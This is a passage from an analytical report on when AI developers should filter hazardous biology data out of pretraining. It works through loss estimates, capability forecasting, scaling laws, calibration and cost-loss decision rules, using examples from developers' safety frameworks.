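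- The tenth model adds a tenth as much risk as the first, provided that the other nine are equally capable and no better protected.

| Loss, as a share of the model's value | Closed, first to cross | Closed, tenth | Open-weight, first | Open-weight, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and weight security | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked life science users | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of a withdrawal | 0.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
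| Harm to the public | 10% | 1% | 200% | 20% |
| **L** | **14%** | **2.6%** | **200%** | **20%** |

L is about $70 million for the first closed model and $13 million for the tenth. For the first open-weight model it is $1 billion, twice what the model is worth. The last column applies only if nine comparable open-weight models already exist. If the other nine are closed, L is still 200% of the model's value.

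Under these assumptions, delaying the launch by a month would cost 4.2% of the model's value, almost three times as much as blocking life science users. That helps explain why a company would release a model with classifiers it knows are too broad.

The chance of an attack is the weakest input, and the developer could replace it with expert estimates of epidemic risk. If an unprotected model added 1 in 10,000 to that chance instead of 1 in 1,000, L for the first closed model would fall to about 5%. At 1 in 100, L would rise to 104%. It would also reach 104% if an attack killed 1 million people, or if the safeguards stopped only half of the added risk. Safeguards that weak are plausible, since the automated attacker succeeded on 57% of its tasks with Opus 4.8.

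The company bears only a small part of L. For the first closed model, the developer and users lose about 4% of the model's value, and the public bears the remaining 10%. A developer that publishes its weights bears almost none of the 200%, apart from legal liability and damage to its reputation, so it has little financial reason to filter.

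## Forecasting whether a run will approach a threshold

To estimate p before freezing the corpus, a developer has to predict how the unfiltered model would score on tests of dangerous skill, and then judge whether a model with those scores would cross a threshold that concerns what people could do with its help. Forecasters have decent methods for the first step but much weaker ones for the second.

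### Extending the trend of past models

The most direct method is to plot earlier models' scores against the computation used to train them and extend the line to the planned run. This requires scores from several models on the same test under similar conditions. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so forecasters often plot the log-odds instead, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 73% has log-odds of about 1.

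Developers also learn to train more capable models with the same computation, so the line should be plotted against effective compute, which is the physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the earlier model. A run with four times the earlier model's computation and methods twice as efficient has eight times its effective compute.

Suppose a developer's last model scored 30% on a virology test, and its models' log-odds have risen by 1 for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The developer treats a score of 60%, or log-odds of 0.405, as the mark of a crossing. For a run with eight times the effective compute, the expected log-odds are

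ln(0.30/0.70) + log₁₀(8) = −0.847 + 0.903 = 0.056

which corresponds to a score of 51%. If forecasts made this way typically miss by 0.6 (one standard deviation), the 60% mark lies 0.58 standard deviations above the expected result. A normal distribution puts 28% of outcomes beyond that point, so p is 28%.

The result depends heavily on which factors the forecaster includes. The table adds one factor at a time. Its last row assumes that later training and tools raise the log-odds by 0.4, and its last column assumes that the forecaster could also be wrong by 0.8 about which score corresponds to crossing the threshold.

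| What the forecaster counts | Expected score | p | p if the 60% mark is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the computation | 44% | 14% | 26% |
| And methods twice as efficient | 51% | 28% | 36% |
| And gains from later training and tools | 61% | 53% | 52% |

Three competent forecasters with the same test results could therefore give p as 14%, 28% or 53%.

A developer with too few models of its own to fit a trend can use an outside one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The log-odds rose by about 2.2. If that took two years, another year at the same pace would bring the score to about 75%. This trend is over time rather than training computation, and it describes frontier models in general, so a smaller company would have to adjust for how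 far it lags behind the frontier.

### Fitting scaling laws to small runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates the size of a training run to its result. Before committing to the large run, the developer trains a series of small models with the planned methods and data, and fits a curve to them. For loss in predicting text, the usual curve is

loss = A + B × N^(−k)

where N is the computation, A is the floor that the loss approaches, and the developer estimates A, B and k from the small runs. The method needs a budget for pilot models. In return, it captures the developer's current efficiency, which a line through older models can only guess at.

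Loss is a poor guide to hazard, because a model that gets slightly better at predicting text may get much better at solving virology problems or no better at all. The developer can instead extrapolate from smaller models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, but small models know too little for this to work well. Even the unfiltered model in Anthropic's filtering experiment scored only 9 points above chance on weapons questions. Smaller models would score close to chance, and the nearly flat line through their scores would be consistent with almost any later rise.

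### Inferring a hazardous skill from general scores

Developers can predict a model's scores on general benchmarks more easily than its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so a forecaster may predict the general scores first and then check how models with similar ones did on the dangerous tasks. This works best for a company that trails the leaders. If it expects its planned model to match a leading model from six months ago, it can use that model's published biology results to estimate how its own will score.

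General and hazardous skills do not always improve together. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, but showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting of complex virology protocols. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four general benchmarks that Google DeepMind listed for both, but it solved 4 of the 12 hardest hacking challenges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6. With so few challenges, the difference could be chance, but the large general gains clearly did not carry over to these challenges.

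Data filters also distort this method. If a leader filtered its corpus, its published biology scores will be lower than those of an unfiltered model with the same general ability. A follower who relies on these scores, usually without knowing about the filter, will set p too low.

### Asking experts and skilled forecasters

The largest survey on this subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, conducted in 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised their estimates for thirteen scenarios about what AI could do.

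The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the VCT and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The median estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a paper by the VCT's developers, reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, against an average of 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

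A later survey found an error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The table gives the median predictions and the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

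| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Predicted by superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Predicted by all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The actual results, about five successful people in one group and four in the other, were not statistically different. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but the forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate.

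Experts expected models to take longer to answer the questions than they did, and they overestimated what novices could do with the answers. Both errors matter for estimating p. Capability thresholds such as CB-1 concern what novices can do, so a forecaster who raises every estimate to correct for the VCT surprise may overestimate p.

Experts' estimates of the harm belong in L rather than p, and they are not very stable either. The survey's jump from 0.3% to 1.5% is 12 in 1,000 a year for all models together, far more than the 1 in 1,000 that the worked example of L assumed for a single unprotected model. But AI had already met the VCT condition when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, and their respondents' median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. After seeing the trial, those who answered again lowered it to 0.2%. This suggests that forecasters may not make the revisions they announce in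 advance, though it does not prove that the 1.5% was wrong, because the two panels were different and companies had added safeguards in the meantime.

### METR's template for companies behind the frontier

The runs with the most uncertain p often belong to companies that trail the leaders. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a policy that these companies can adapt, the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. It leaves most cut-off scores blank and gives reference scores to help a company choose them. For example, on BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%.

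The company follows light rules while three conditions hold. Its models must score below a chosen level on general benchmarks, which METR suggests setting under the early 2024 frontier. They must also score substantially below experts and leading models on inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. Finally, the company must not have specially trained them on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, stricter rules take effect.

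Under the light rules, the company commits to fitting scaling laws that forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed the chosen scores. It gives these forecasts to an outside auditor every three to six months, and the responsible team regularly tells the chief executive and staff when a model may exceed a score.

In the example above, the developer would calculate the required increase in effective compute as

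10^(0.405 + 0.847) ≈ 18

so it would expect to reach the 60% mark at 18 times the effective compute of its last model. With a typical error of 0.6 in either direction, the answer ranges from about 4.5 times to about 71 times. A planned increase of eightfold falls inside that range, so the developer cannot rule out a crossing, although its central forecast has the model stopping well short.

The stricter rules also require a safety case before each scale-up. The company must use test results, scaling laws and transcripts to argue that the next increase will not take a model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary protections, and a third party must approve the argument. The company then retests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months.

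Google DeepMind aimed for something similar in its 2024 framework, with tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned a safety buffer so that a test would flag a model before it reached the dangerous level. At the example's rate of improvement, a sixfold increase adds 0.78 to the log-odds, so a developer worried about a score of 60% would have to set its alert threshold at about 41%, and lower still to allow for error.

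METR's template has two gaps for a developer deciding whether to filter. It produces a compute level and an approved argument, not a probability, so the developer still has to estimate p. For biological weapons, it lists only protections for a finished model, as Anthropic's plan does.

The general benchmark condition also no longer separates risky runs from safe ones. Leading open-weight models now trail the frontier by months, so almost any serious large run would exceed the scores of early 2024. A company cannot sensibly raise the cut-off to match today's frontier, because several of today's leading models have already reached a dangerous level. Companies therefore have to rely on the hazard tests to identify risky runs.

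### Why forecasts miss

Some skills appear suddenly because a task requires many correct steps, so steady improvement on each step produces a sharp rise in completed tasks. If an attack takes ten steps and the model has to get every one right, a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes 3% of attacks. At 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. On ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never produced a complete exploit, while Mythos 5 did so in about a third of its attempts. A forecaster who had only the earlier models' complete exploits would have had almost no trend to extrapolate.

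Tests of separate steps give earlier notice. Google DeepMind built one for cybersecurity that covers reconnaissance, making tools, using them and avoiding detection. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, the company wrote that two of its older sets of hacking challenges had become too easy and a third was still too hard, so none was very useful for measuring progress. The test of separate steps showed a clear gain over the previous generation.

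Biology tests also saturate, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer measure improvement. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight companies' evaluations and found that the companies most often reported public benchmarks, which saturate quickly. A forecaster can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but then has no past scores to extrapolate from.

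Algorithmic progress can make a forecast inaccurate even when the forecaster allows for it. Pilot runs measure the efficiency of the developer's current methods. If the company's researchers find a better method between the forecast and the run, or adopt a rival's, the forecast is out of date. In the worked example, overlooking a doubling of efficiency cut p from 28% to 14%.

Training after pretraining can also make a model trigger an alarm that others in its family did not. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it considers several lines of reasoning in parallel and had additional reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a gain of 0.66 in log-odds, more than the 0.4 assumed in the worked example. Deep Think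 was the first Gemini model to trigger the company's alarm for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer choosing a corpus has to forecast the capabilities of the most capable model it will ever build on that corpus, including versions it has not yet planned.

Even if a forecast predicts a model's score exactly, people can disagree about whether that score reaches the threshold. OpenAI classed o3 as below its High level for biology in June 2025, two months after the model matched the top virologists on the VCT. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute associated that result with a fivefold increase in risk.

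Developers also reword their thresholds, which makes it unfair to score a forecast made under one wording against a verdict reached under another. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons uplift originally described a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and substantially increase the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions, and the threshold now requires additional expected harm at severe scale in set scenarios. In April 2026 it added another kind of level, the tracked capability level, in some domains.

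### What happened after public warnings

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are one of the few published attempts to forecast a model's capabilities. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, they flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Where appropriate, the company also assesses the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before training starts, which is the forecast needed to decide whether to filter the training data.

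Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's cyber alarm in 2025. The company judged that the model was below the critical level but thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach it, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish, and the company concluded that it was also below the critical level. The company reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to an extract from that model's card published by the site ConductAtlas.

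By September 2026 Google was more cautious, withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The restriction does not establish that the model crossed the cyber threshold, and the "next few months" in the 2025 warning had long since passed anyway.

The weapons alarm in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) concerned a finished model. In August 2025 the company could not say whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it added protections while it investigated. By November it had decided that the model had not, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alarm under the reworded threshold. The evidence for Gemini 3 Pro included early results from the trial by Active Site, a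 nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories.

OpenAI's warning held up better. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High, which it defines as meaningful assistance that enables novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. It has since treated GPT-5.5 and the model described in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* as High.

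The warning was right, but it named no model or date, so it would have been hard to prove wrong. It would have helped with a filtering decision only if it had reached the people choosing the next corpus before they finalized it. Treating a model as High may also be a precaution rather than a finding that it reached the threshold, as with Claude Opus 4.

### Hit rates, false-alarm rates and calibration

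A developer can judge a forecasting method by comparing its warnings with what happened. Among runs that would cross the threshold, the hit rate is the share that received a warning. The false-alarm rate is the same share among runs that would stay below the threshold. A method that warns about every run has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so using it is equivalent to filtering by default. The decision rule uses both rates, along with C and L.

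The false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs that trigger a warning, is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are false. If few runs cross the threshold, a method with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false warnings, because most of the runs it assesses are harmless.

If a forecasting method gives probabilities, the developer also needs them to be calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies. If they are, about a fifth of the runs given a 20% chance of crossing the threshold will cross it. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gave every run a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated if a fifth of all runs crossed, but would not help the developer choose which runs to filter.

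The public record is far too small to estimate any of these. If each developer's warning counts as a prediction that a crossing was close or had already happened, only OpenAI's, one of three, came true, by the company's own judgment. That is the only crossing among them, so the hit rate (the share of crossings that were predicted) is one out of one, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%. Even if ten out of ten crossings had been predicted, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 69%.

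Calculating a false-alarm rate requires a count of the runs that stayed below the threshold without a warning, and companies have little reason to publish those. Google DeepMind's cyber alarm has gone off for four published models in a row, and none of them crossed the threshold. But the four models are closely related, and the company deliberately set the alarm to go off early.

Checking a forecaster's calibration takes even more data. If a forecaster gave each of 20 runs a 20% chance of crossing the threshold and four of them crossed, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. One company probably won't do 20 large runs close to the same threshold within several years. Pooling companies' results would help, but their thresholds differ in wording and baseline. Filtered runs don't help, because nobody sees whether the unfiltered model would have crossed.

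A developer can build a longer track record by forecasting test scores as well as threshold crossings. Even a small run produces dozens of scores within weeks, and the developer can compare each with a prediction it recorded beforehand. After a few runs, it would know whether its typical error was 0.6 in log-odds or twice that. It would still have to guess which score marks a crossing. The best evidence on that comes from trials with people, like Active Site's, which take months and can only test models that already exist.

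## Setting the decision rule from the odds and the costs

With estimates of C, e, L and p, a developer can compare the expected cost of filtering a run with the expected cost of not filtering it. All the figures below are illustrative. Most come from the worked examples of a $100 million run whose model is worth $500 million, and the rest are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

### Deriving the critical probability

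A developer that leaves a run unfiltered loses L if the model crosses the threshold and nothing if it stays below. The chance of a crossing is p, so the expected cost is

pL

A developer that filters pays C in either case. The filter averts a share e of the loss, so if the unfiltered model would have crossed, the remaining loss is (1 − e)L. The expected cost is

C + p(1 − e)L

Filtering is worthwhile when this is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves

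C < peL

and dividing by eL gives the critical probability:

p > C/(eL) = p*

Suppose C is 3, L is 100 and e is 0.5, so that p* is 3/50, or 6%. If p is 10%, the expected cost is 10 without the filter and 3 + 5 = 8 with it, so the developer should filter. If p is 4%, the expected cost is 4 without the filter and 3 + 2 = 5 with it, so the developer should not filter. If C is larger than eL, p* exceeds 100%, and the filter costs more than it saves even when a crossing is certain.

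Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. A council that grits its roads pays C, and one that doesn't loses L if ice forms. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the idea to a 1922 paper by Ångström, while *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather forecaster, credits the model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Richardson's *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2000) uses it to measure what a forecast is worth to the people who act on it.

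In the simplest cost-loss model, protection averts the whole loss, and the critical probability is C/L. This ratio is often low. Richardson lists published values of 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.03 for drying raisins. When protection is partial, Richardson divides the cost by the part of the loss that the action can avert, which is eL for a filter.

Richardson's general formula also lets the cost of protection depend on what happens. This matters for filtering, because C is probably lower when the unfiltered model would have crossed. Its developer would then have put classifiers in front of it, and many of the biologists who miss the filtered knowledge would have been unable to use it anyway. If C is 3% of the model's value when the model would have stayed below the threshold but only 1.5% when it would have crossed, and eL is 7%, the critical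 probability is

3 / (7 + 3 − 1.5) = 35%

compared with 43% if C were 3% in both cases. The simple formula therefore leans slightly against filtering.

### The critical probability for the example company

The table combines the earlier estimates of C and L with values of e for a model that would land just above the threshold. On a closed model, the assumed e is 0.2 for a narrow filter and 0.5 for a broad one. On an open-weight model, these values fall to 0.12 and 0.3, on the assumption that 60% of the harm would come from people who never get a copy with the knowledge restored.

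| Model that would cross | Filter | C | e | L | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, first | Narrow | 0.9% | 0.2 | 14% | 32% |
| Closed, first | Broad | 3% | 0.5 | 14% | 43% |
| Closed, first | Broad, with a restored version | 1.75% | 0.5 | 14% | 25% |
| Closed, tenth | Broad | 3% | 0.5 | 2.6% | Over 100% |
| Open-weight, first | Narrow | 0.9% | 0.12 | 200% | 4% |
| Open-weight, first | Broad | 3% | 0.3 | 200% | 5% |
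| Open-weight, tenth | Broad | 3% | 0.3 | 20% | 50% |

The same broad filter is worth using for one model at a 5% chance of crossing, but not worth using for another however likely crossing is. Someone who argues for default filtering with an open-weight release in mind and someone who argues against it with a closed model in mind may therefore both be right.

Filtering may not be worthwhile even when p is high. If the unfiltered model would land far above the threshold, e for a closed model is probably below 0.15, and even at 0.15, p* for the broad filter would be 143%. A company in this position should ask whether the filter would help at the next threshold, since the model may be closer to that one and e higher.

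### Comparing the three policies

Forecast-triggered filtering resembles the "if-then commitments" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, in which a company promises a specific response when a model reaches a set level of capability. With forecast-triggered filtering, however, the developer must act on a prediction of the model's capability level.

Suppose the forecaster either flags a run or does not. Default and forecast-triggered filtering both filter the flagged runs, so they differ only on the unflagged ones. Forecast-triggered filtering saves C on each unflagged run but gives up eL on each one that crosses. It is therefore the better policy only if the chance that an unflagged run crosses is below p*.

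Triggered filtering differs from never filtering only on runs with an alarm. It costs C on each of those runs and averts eL on each one that would have crossed, so it is better than never filtering only if the chance of crossing after an alarm is above p*.

Both chances depend on the base rate, which is the share of all runs that would cross without a filter, as well as on the forecaster's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Take 100 runs with a base rate of 30%, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%:

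| | Would cross | Would stay below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Quiet forecast | 6 | 56 | 62 |

After an alarm, the chance of crossing is 24/38, or 63%. After a quiet forecast, it is 6/62, or about 10%. Filtering only after an alarm is the best policy if p* is between 10% and 63%. If p* is below 10%, the developer should filter every run, and if it is above 63%, the developer should filter none.

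The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates with the same forecaster. The last two columns show the best policy with the broad filter for the first open-weight model to cross (p* = 5%) and the first closed one (p* = 43%).

| Base rate | Chance after a quiet forecast | Chance after an alarm | Best policy if p* is 5% | Best policy if p* is 43% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 94% | Filter every run | Filter every run |
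| 30% | 10% | 63% | Filter every run | Filter after an alarm |
| 2% | 0.5% | 7.5% | Filter after an alarm | Filter nothing |

The 80% row describes a company at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossing. For them, the chance of crossing is still even when this forecaster predicts no crossing. At 2%, which might describe a small company's runs, the chance is low even when the forecaster predicts a crossing.

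A real forecaster's hit rate and false-alarm rate would probably vary with the base rate. Runs far from the threshold are easy to forecast, and companies with a base rate near 30% probably have more runs close to the threshold. Forecasts may therefore be least accurate for the companies that would benefit most from them.

For the first closed model at a base rate of 30%, the expected costs per run, as a share of the model's value, are:

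| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Filter every run | 5.1% |
| Filter nothing | 4.2% |
| Filter after an alarm | 3.7% |
| Filter with a perfect forecast | 3.0% |

Filtering only when the forecast calls for it saves the company and the public about $2.7 million a run compared with filtering nothing, and $7.2 million compared with filtering everything. Richardson measures a forecast's value as its savings over the better of those two fixed policies, divided by the savings a perfect forecast would achieve over the same policy. Here that value is 45%. Its maximum, reached when p* equals the base rate, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 60% for this forecaster.

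The forecast's value can also be negative. With a p* of 5% and a base rate of 30%, a developer that followed this forecaster's alarms would do worse than one that filtered every run. The European weather centre ECMWF advises users in that position to ignore the forecast and act on the base rate alone.

### Moving the alarm to suit the costs

That result depends on the probability at which the forecaster chose to issue a warning. If the forecaster gives probabilities instead, each developer can choose its own threshold for acting. Richardson shows that people with cheap protection and large potential losses gain most from acting at low probabilities, and that an arbitrary threshold can waste much of a forecast's value.

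Suppose the forecaster's scores for runs that cross and runs that don't follow two equally wide bell curves. An alarm level that gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% is halfway between their peaks. For a developer with a base rate of 30% and a p* of 5%, the best alarm level is much lower. At that level, the same forecaster would catch 98% of crossings and raise false alarms on 66% of runs that don't cross.

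Filtering only when a forecast calls for it is now better than filtering by default. The developer leaves about a quarter of its runs unfiltered, and only about 2% of those would cross the threshold. For the first open-weight model, filtering costs $15 million (C) and would avert $300 million in losses if the model crossed (eL), so relying on the forecast saves about $2 million a run on average.

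The advantage disappears if the forecaster is slightly worse than the developer believes. With a true hit rate of 95% instead of 98%, triggering would cost about $0.7 million more per run than filtering everything. A developer with a low p* needs to know the forecaster's hit rate to within a few percentage points before it can safely skip the filter, and nobody has a long enough track record to estimate it that precisely.

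The rule also assumes calibrated probabilities. If 40% of the runs that a forecaster rates at 20% cross the threshold, the developer can treat 20% as 40%, as Richardson recommends for weather forecasts. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) also calls the ideal trigger p*, but does not adopt it directly, because it is right only for a perfectly calibrated forecast. Instead, the paper tests a range of triggers on past data and reports the best value the forecasts could have delivered. Both methods need past cases, and a developer that has done only two or three large runs has too few.

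### Alarms that are mostly false

A low p* can require a developer to act on alarms that are usually false. With a base rate of 2% and a p* of 5%, triggering is the best policy in the table, even though more than 90% of alarms are false.

Roulston and Smith make this point with Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They put the cost of the villagers' response at $60, for six people losing an hour's work, and the value of the sheep at risk at $600. At those values, the villagers should run up the hill whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even if up to 90% of the cries are false, but in the story they gave up after two or three false alarms.

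Roulston and Smith then suppose that people comply less often as false alarms become more common. In that case, the best warning level can be far above C/L. In their simplest version, compliance rises in step with the warning level and all forecast probabilities are equally common. If the cost of acting is tiny compared with the loss, the best level in this version is 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's severe weather service used for its early warnings. Raising the level helps less for rare events and for people who respond only to near-certain warnings.

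The staff who choose a training corpus could lose patience in the same way, because they would see benchmark scores fall after each filtered run but not the harm the filter prevented. Google DeepMind's cyber alarm has already gone off for four models, none of which crossed the threshold it warns about.

A company has more control over its staff than a weather service has over the public, so it can commit in advance to filter automatically when p exceeds p* and require a senior executive to sign any exception. If it doubts that this commitment would hold, it should either raise the trigger above p* only as far as its staff's reluctance requires, or filter by default, which doesn't depend on anyone believing a warning.

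### How uncertainty moves the trigger

Many developers will forecast a test score before they have a probability. The trigger can be expressed as a score. Let m be the expected score of the unfiltered model, s the typical error of the forecast (one standard deviation) and T the score that marks a crossing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true score exceeds T is

p = Φ((m − T)/s)

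where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. The chance exceeds p* when

m > T − z·s

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share p* of the distribution above it. Statisticians call this the normal quantile of 1 − p*. For a p* of 5%, z is 1.64.

If the threshold score is 50 and the forecast error is 12, the trigger is 50 − 1.64 × 12, or about 30. If the error is 5, the trigger is about 42. The developer with the larger error therefore has to filter runs that it expects to finish as much as about 20 points below the threshold.

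Laboratories make the same adjustment when they certify products. JCGM (2012), the international committee that writes guides on measurement, publishes the formula with a table of z for various levels of risk. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from Britain's accreditation service, explains that if a laboratory accepts every reading up to the limit, an item measured exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being passed wrongly. Laboratories can therefore leave a margin, called a guard band, between the limit and the highest reading they will accept. If food must stay below 4°C, the laboratory passes it only if the reading is no higher than 4°C minus the thermometer's uncertainty, so a less accurate thermometer needs a wider margin.

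A developer with a high p* needs a margin on the other side of the threshold. The table gives the trigger score for several values of p* when the threshold is 50.

| p* | z | Trigger if the error is 5 | Trigger if the error is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 38 | 22 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 42 | 30 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 46 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | −0.84 | 54 | 60 |

When p* is below one half, the developer may filter runs that will probably stay below the threshold, to guard against a surprise. A less precise forecast makes a surprise more likely. If the expected score is 38, the chance of passing 50 is about 1% with an error of 5 and 16% with an error of 12. A developer with a p* of 5% would filter only in the second case.

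When p* is above one half, the filter is expensive or weak, and the developer wants to be fairly sure of a crossing before it filters. A vaguer forecast makes it less sure. If the expected score is 56, the chance of passing 50 is 88% with an error of 5 but 69% with an error of 12. A developer with a p* of 80% would filter given the first forecast but not the second. "When in doubt, filter" is therefore good advice only for developers whose p* is below one half. When p* is exactly one half, the size of the error doesn't affect the decision.

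The size of the margin can decide the whole policy. In the earlier worked forecast, the threshold was a virology score of 60%, or log-odds of 0.405, and the typical error was 0.6. With a p* of 5%, the trigger is

0.405 − 1.64 × 0.6 = −0.58

which is a score of 36%. If the developer is also unsure by 0.8 which score marks a crossing, the two errors combine to 1.0, since √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, and the trigger falls to 22%. The developer's last model scored 30%, so it would filter every larger run. For this developer, forecast-triggered filtering has become default filtering.

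### A narrow filter by default and a broader one on a trigger

The analysis so far assumes the developer has one filter to use or leave out, but filters vary in strength. Examples include the strong and weak filters of O'Brien and colleagues and the nested filters in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the narrowest of which removed only viruses that infect humans.

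A developer that scores every document once and keeps the scores can change the filter's strength with almost no extra work. It can then choose the cut-off on the last day before the corpus freezes, using the latest forecast.

The same arithmetic that gives p* also gives the cut-off for a single document. If the classifier scores in O'Brien and colleagues' filter were calibrated probabilities, their cut-off of 0.0105 would be right for someone who thought missing a hazardous document was about 95 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Rathi and Radford mostly chose cut-offs that maximise F1, which combines precision and recall but does not reflect how bad each kind of error is. A developer whose potential loss is large should usually choose a lower cut-off than the one that maximises F1.

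To decide between two strengths, the developer compares the extra cost of the broader filter with the extra harm it averts. The broader filter is worthwhile when

p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((e₂ − e₁)L)

where C₁ and e₁ describe the narrow filter and C₂ and e₂ the broad one. The developer pays for building the filter whatever the forecast turns out to be, so this cost should not affect the choice for a particular run. Without it, the example company's narrow filter costs 0.45% of the model's value instead of 0.9%, and the broad one about 2.55% instead of 3%.

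| Model that would cross | The narrow filter is worthwhile above | The broad filter beats it above |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, first | 16% | 50% |
| Open-weight, first | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| Open-weight, tenth | 19% | 58% |

Filtering narrowly by default and broadly after an alarm is the best policy when the chance after a quiet forecast lies between a row's two figures and the chance after an alarm lies above both. With the 80%/20% forecaster, a company that might release the first open-weight model to cross meets this condition at a base rate of 10%, where the chance is 2.7% after a quiet forecast and 31% after an alarm. A company that might release the first closed model to cross meets it at a base rate of 50%, where the chances are 20% and 80%.

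At a base rate of 30%, the open-weight developer should filter every run broadly, since the chance of crossing is still 10% when the forecast raises no alarm. The closed developer should filter broadly after an alarm and not filter otherwise, so neither company should use the graded policy.

On the score scale, with a threshold of 50 and an error of 12, the closed developer would use no filter below a forecast of 38, the narrow filter from 38 to 50 and the broad filter above that. Laboratories also use rules with more than two outcomes. In one of UKAS's examples, a laboratory passes an item at a pressure up to 120 kilopascals, fails it above 130 and retests it in between. A developer whose forecast falls near a trigger could likewise train a few more pilot models before it finalizes the training corpus, if training them would cost less than the mistake it might prevent.

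The case for the graded policy depends on the narrow filter being useful, which is its least certain assumption. Anthropic found that narrow filters had relatively small effects. If the narrow filter's e were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the closed developer would need a 64% chance of crossing to justify using it, but the broad filter would be worthwhile from 36%, so the developer should never use the narrow one. The protein researchers trained no models with their two narrowest filters at the largest size, so their results don't show how much a narrow filter achieves at the size where the broad ones had their greatest effect.

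Offering vetted users a restored version cuts the broad filter's cost to about 1.3% once the filter exists. The closed developer should then prefer the broad filter at any p above 20%, and the narrow filter would be best only between 16% and 20%.

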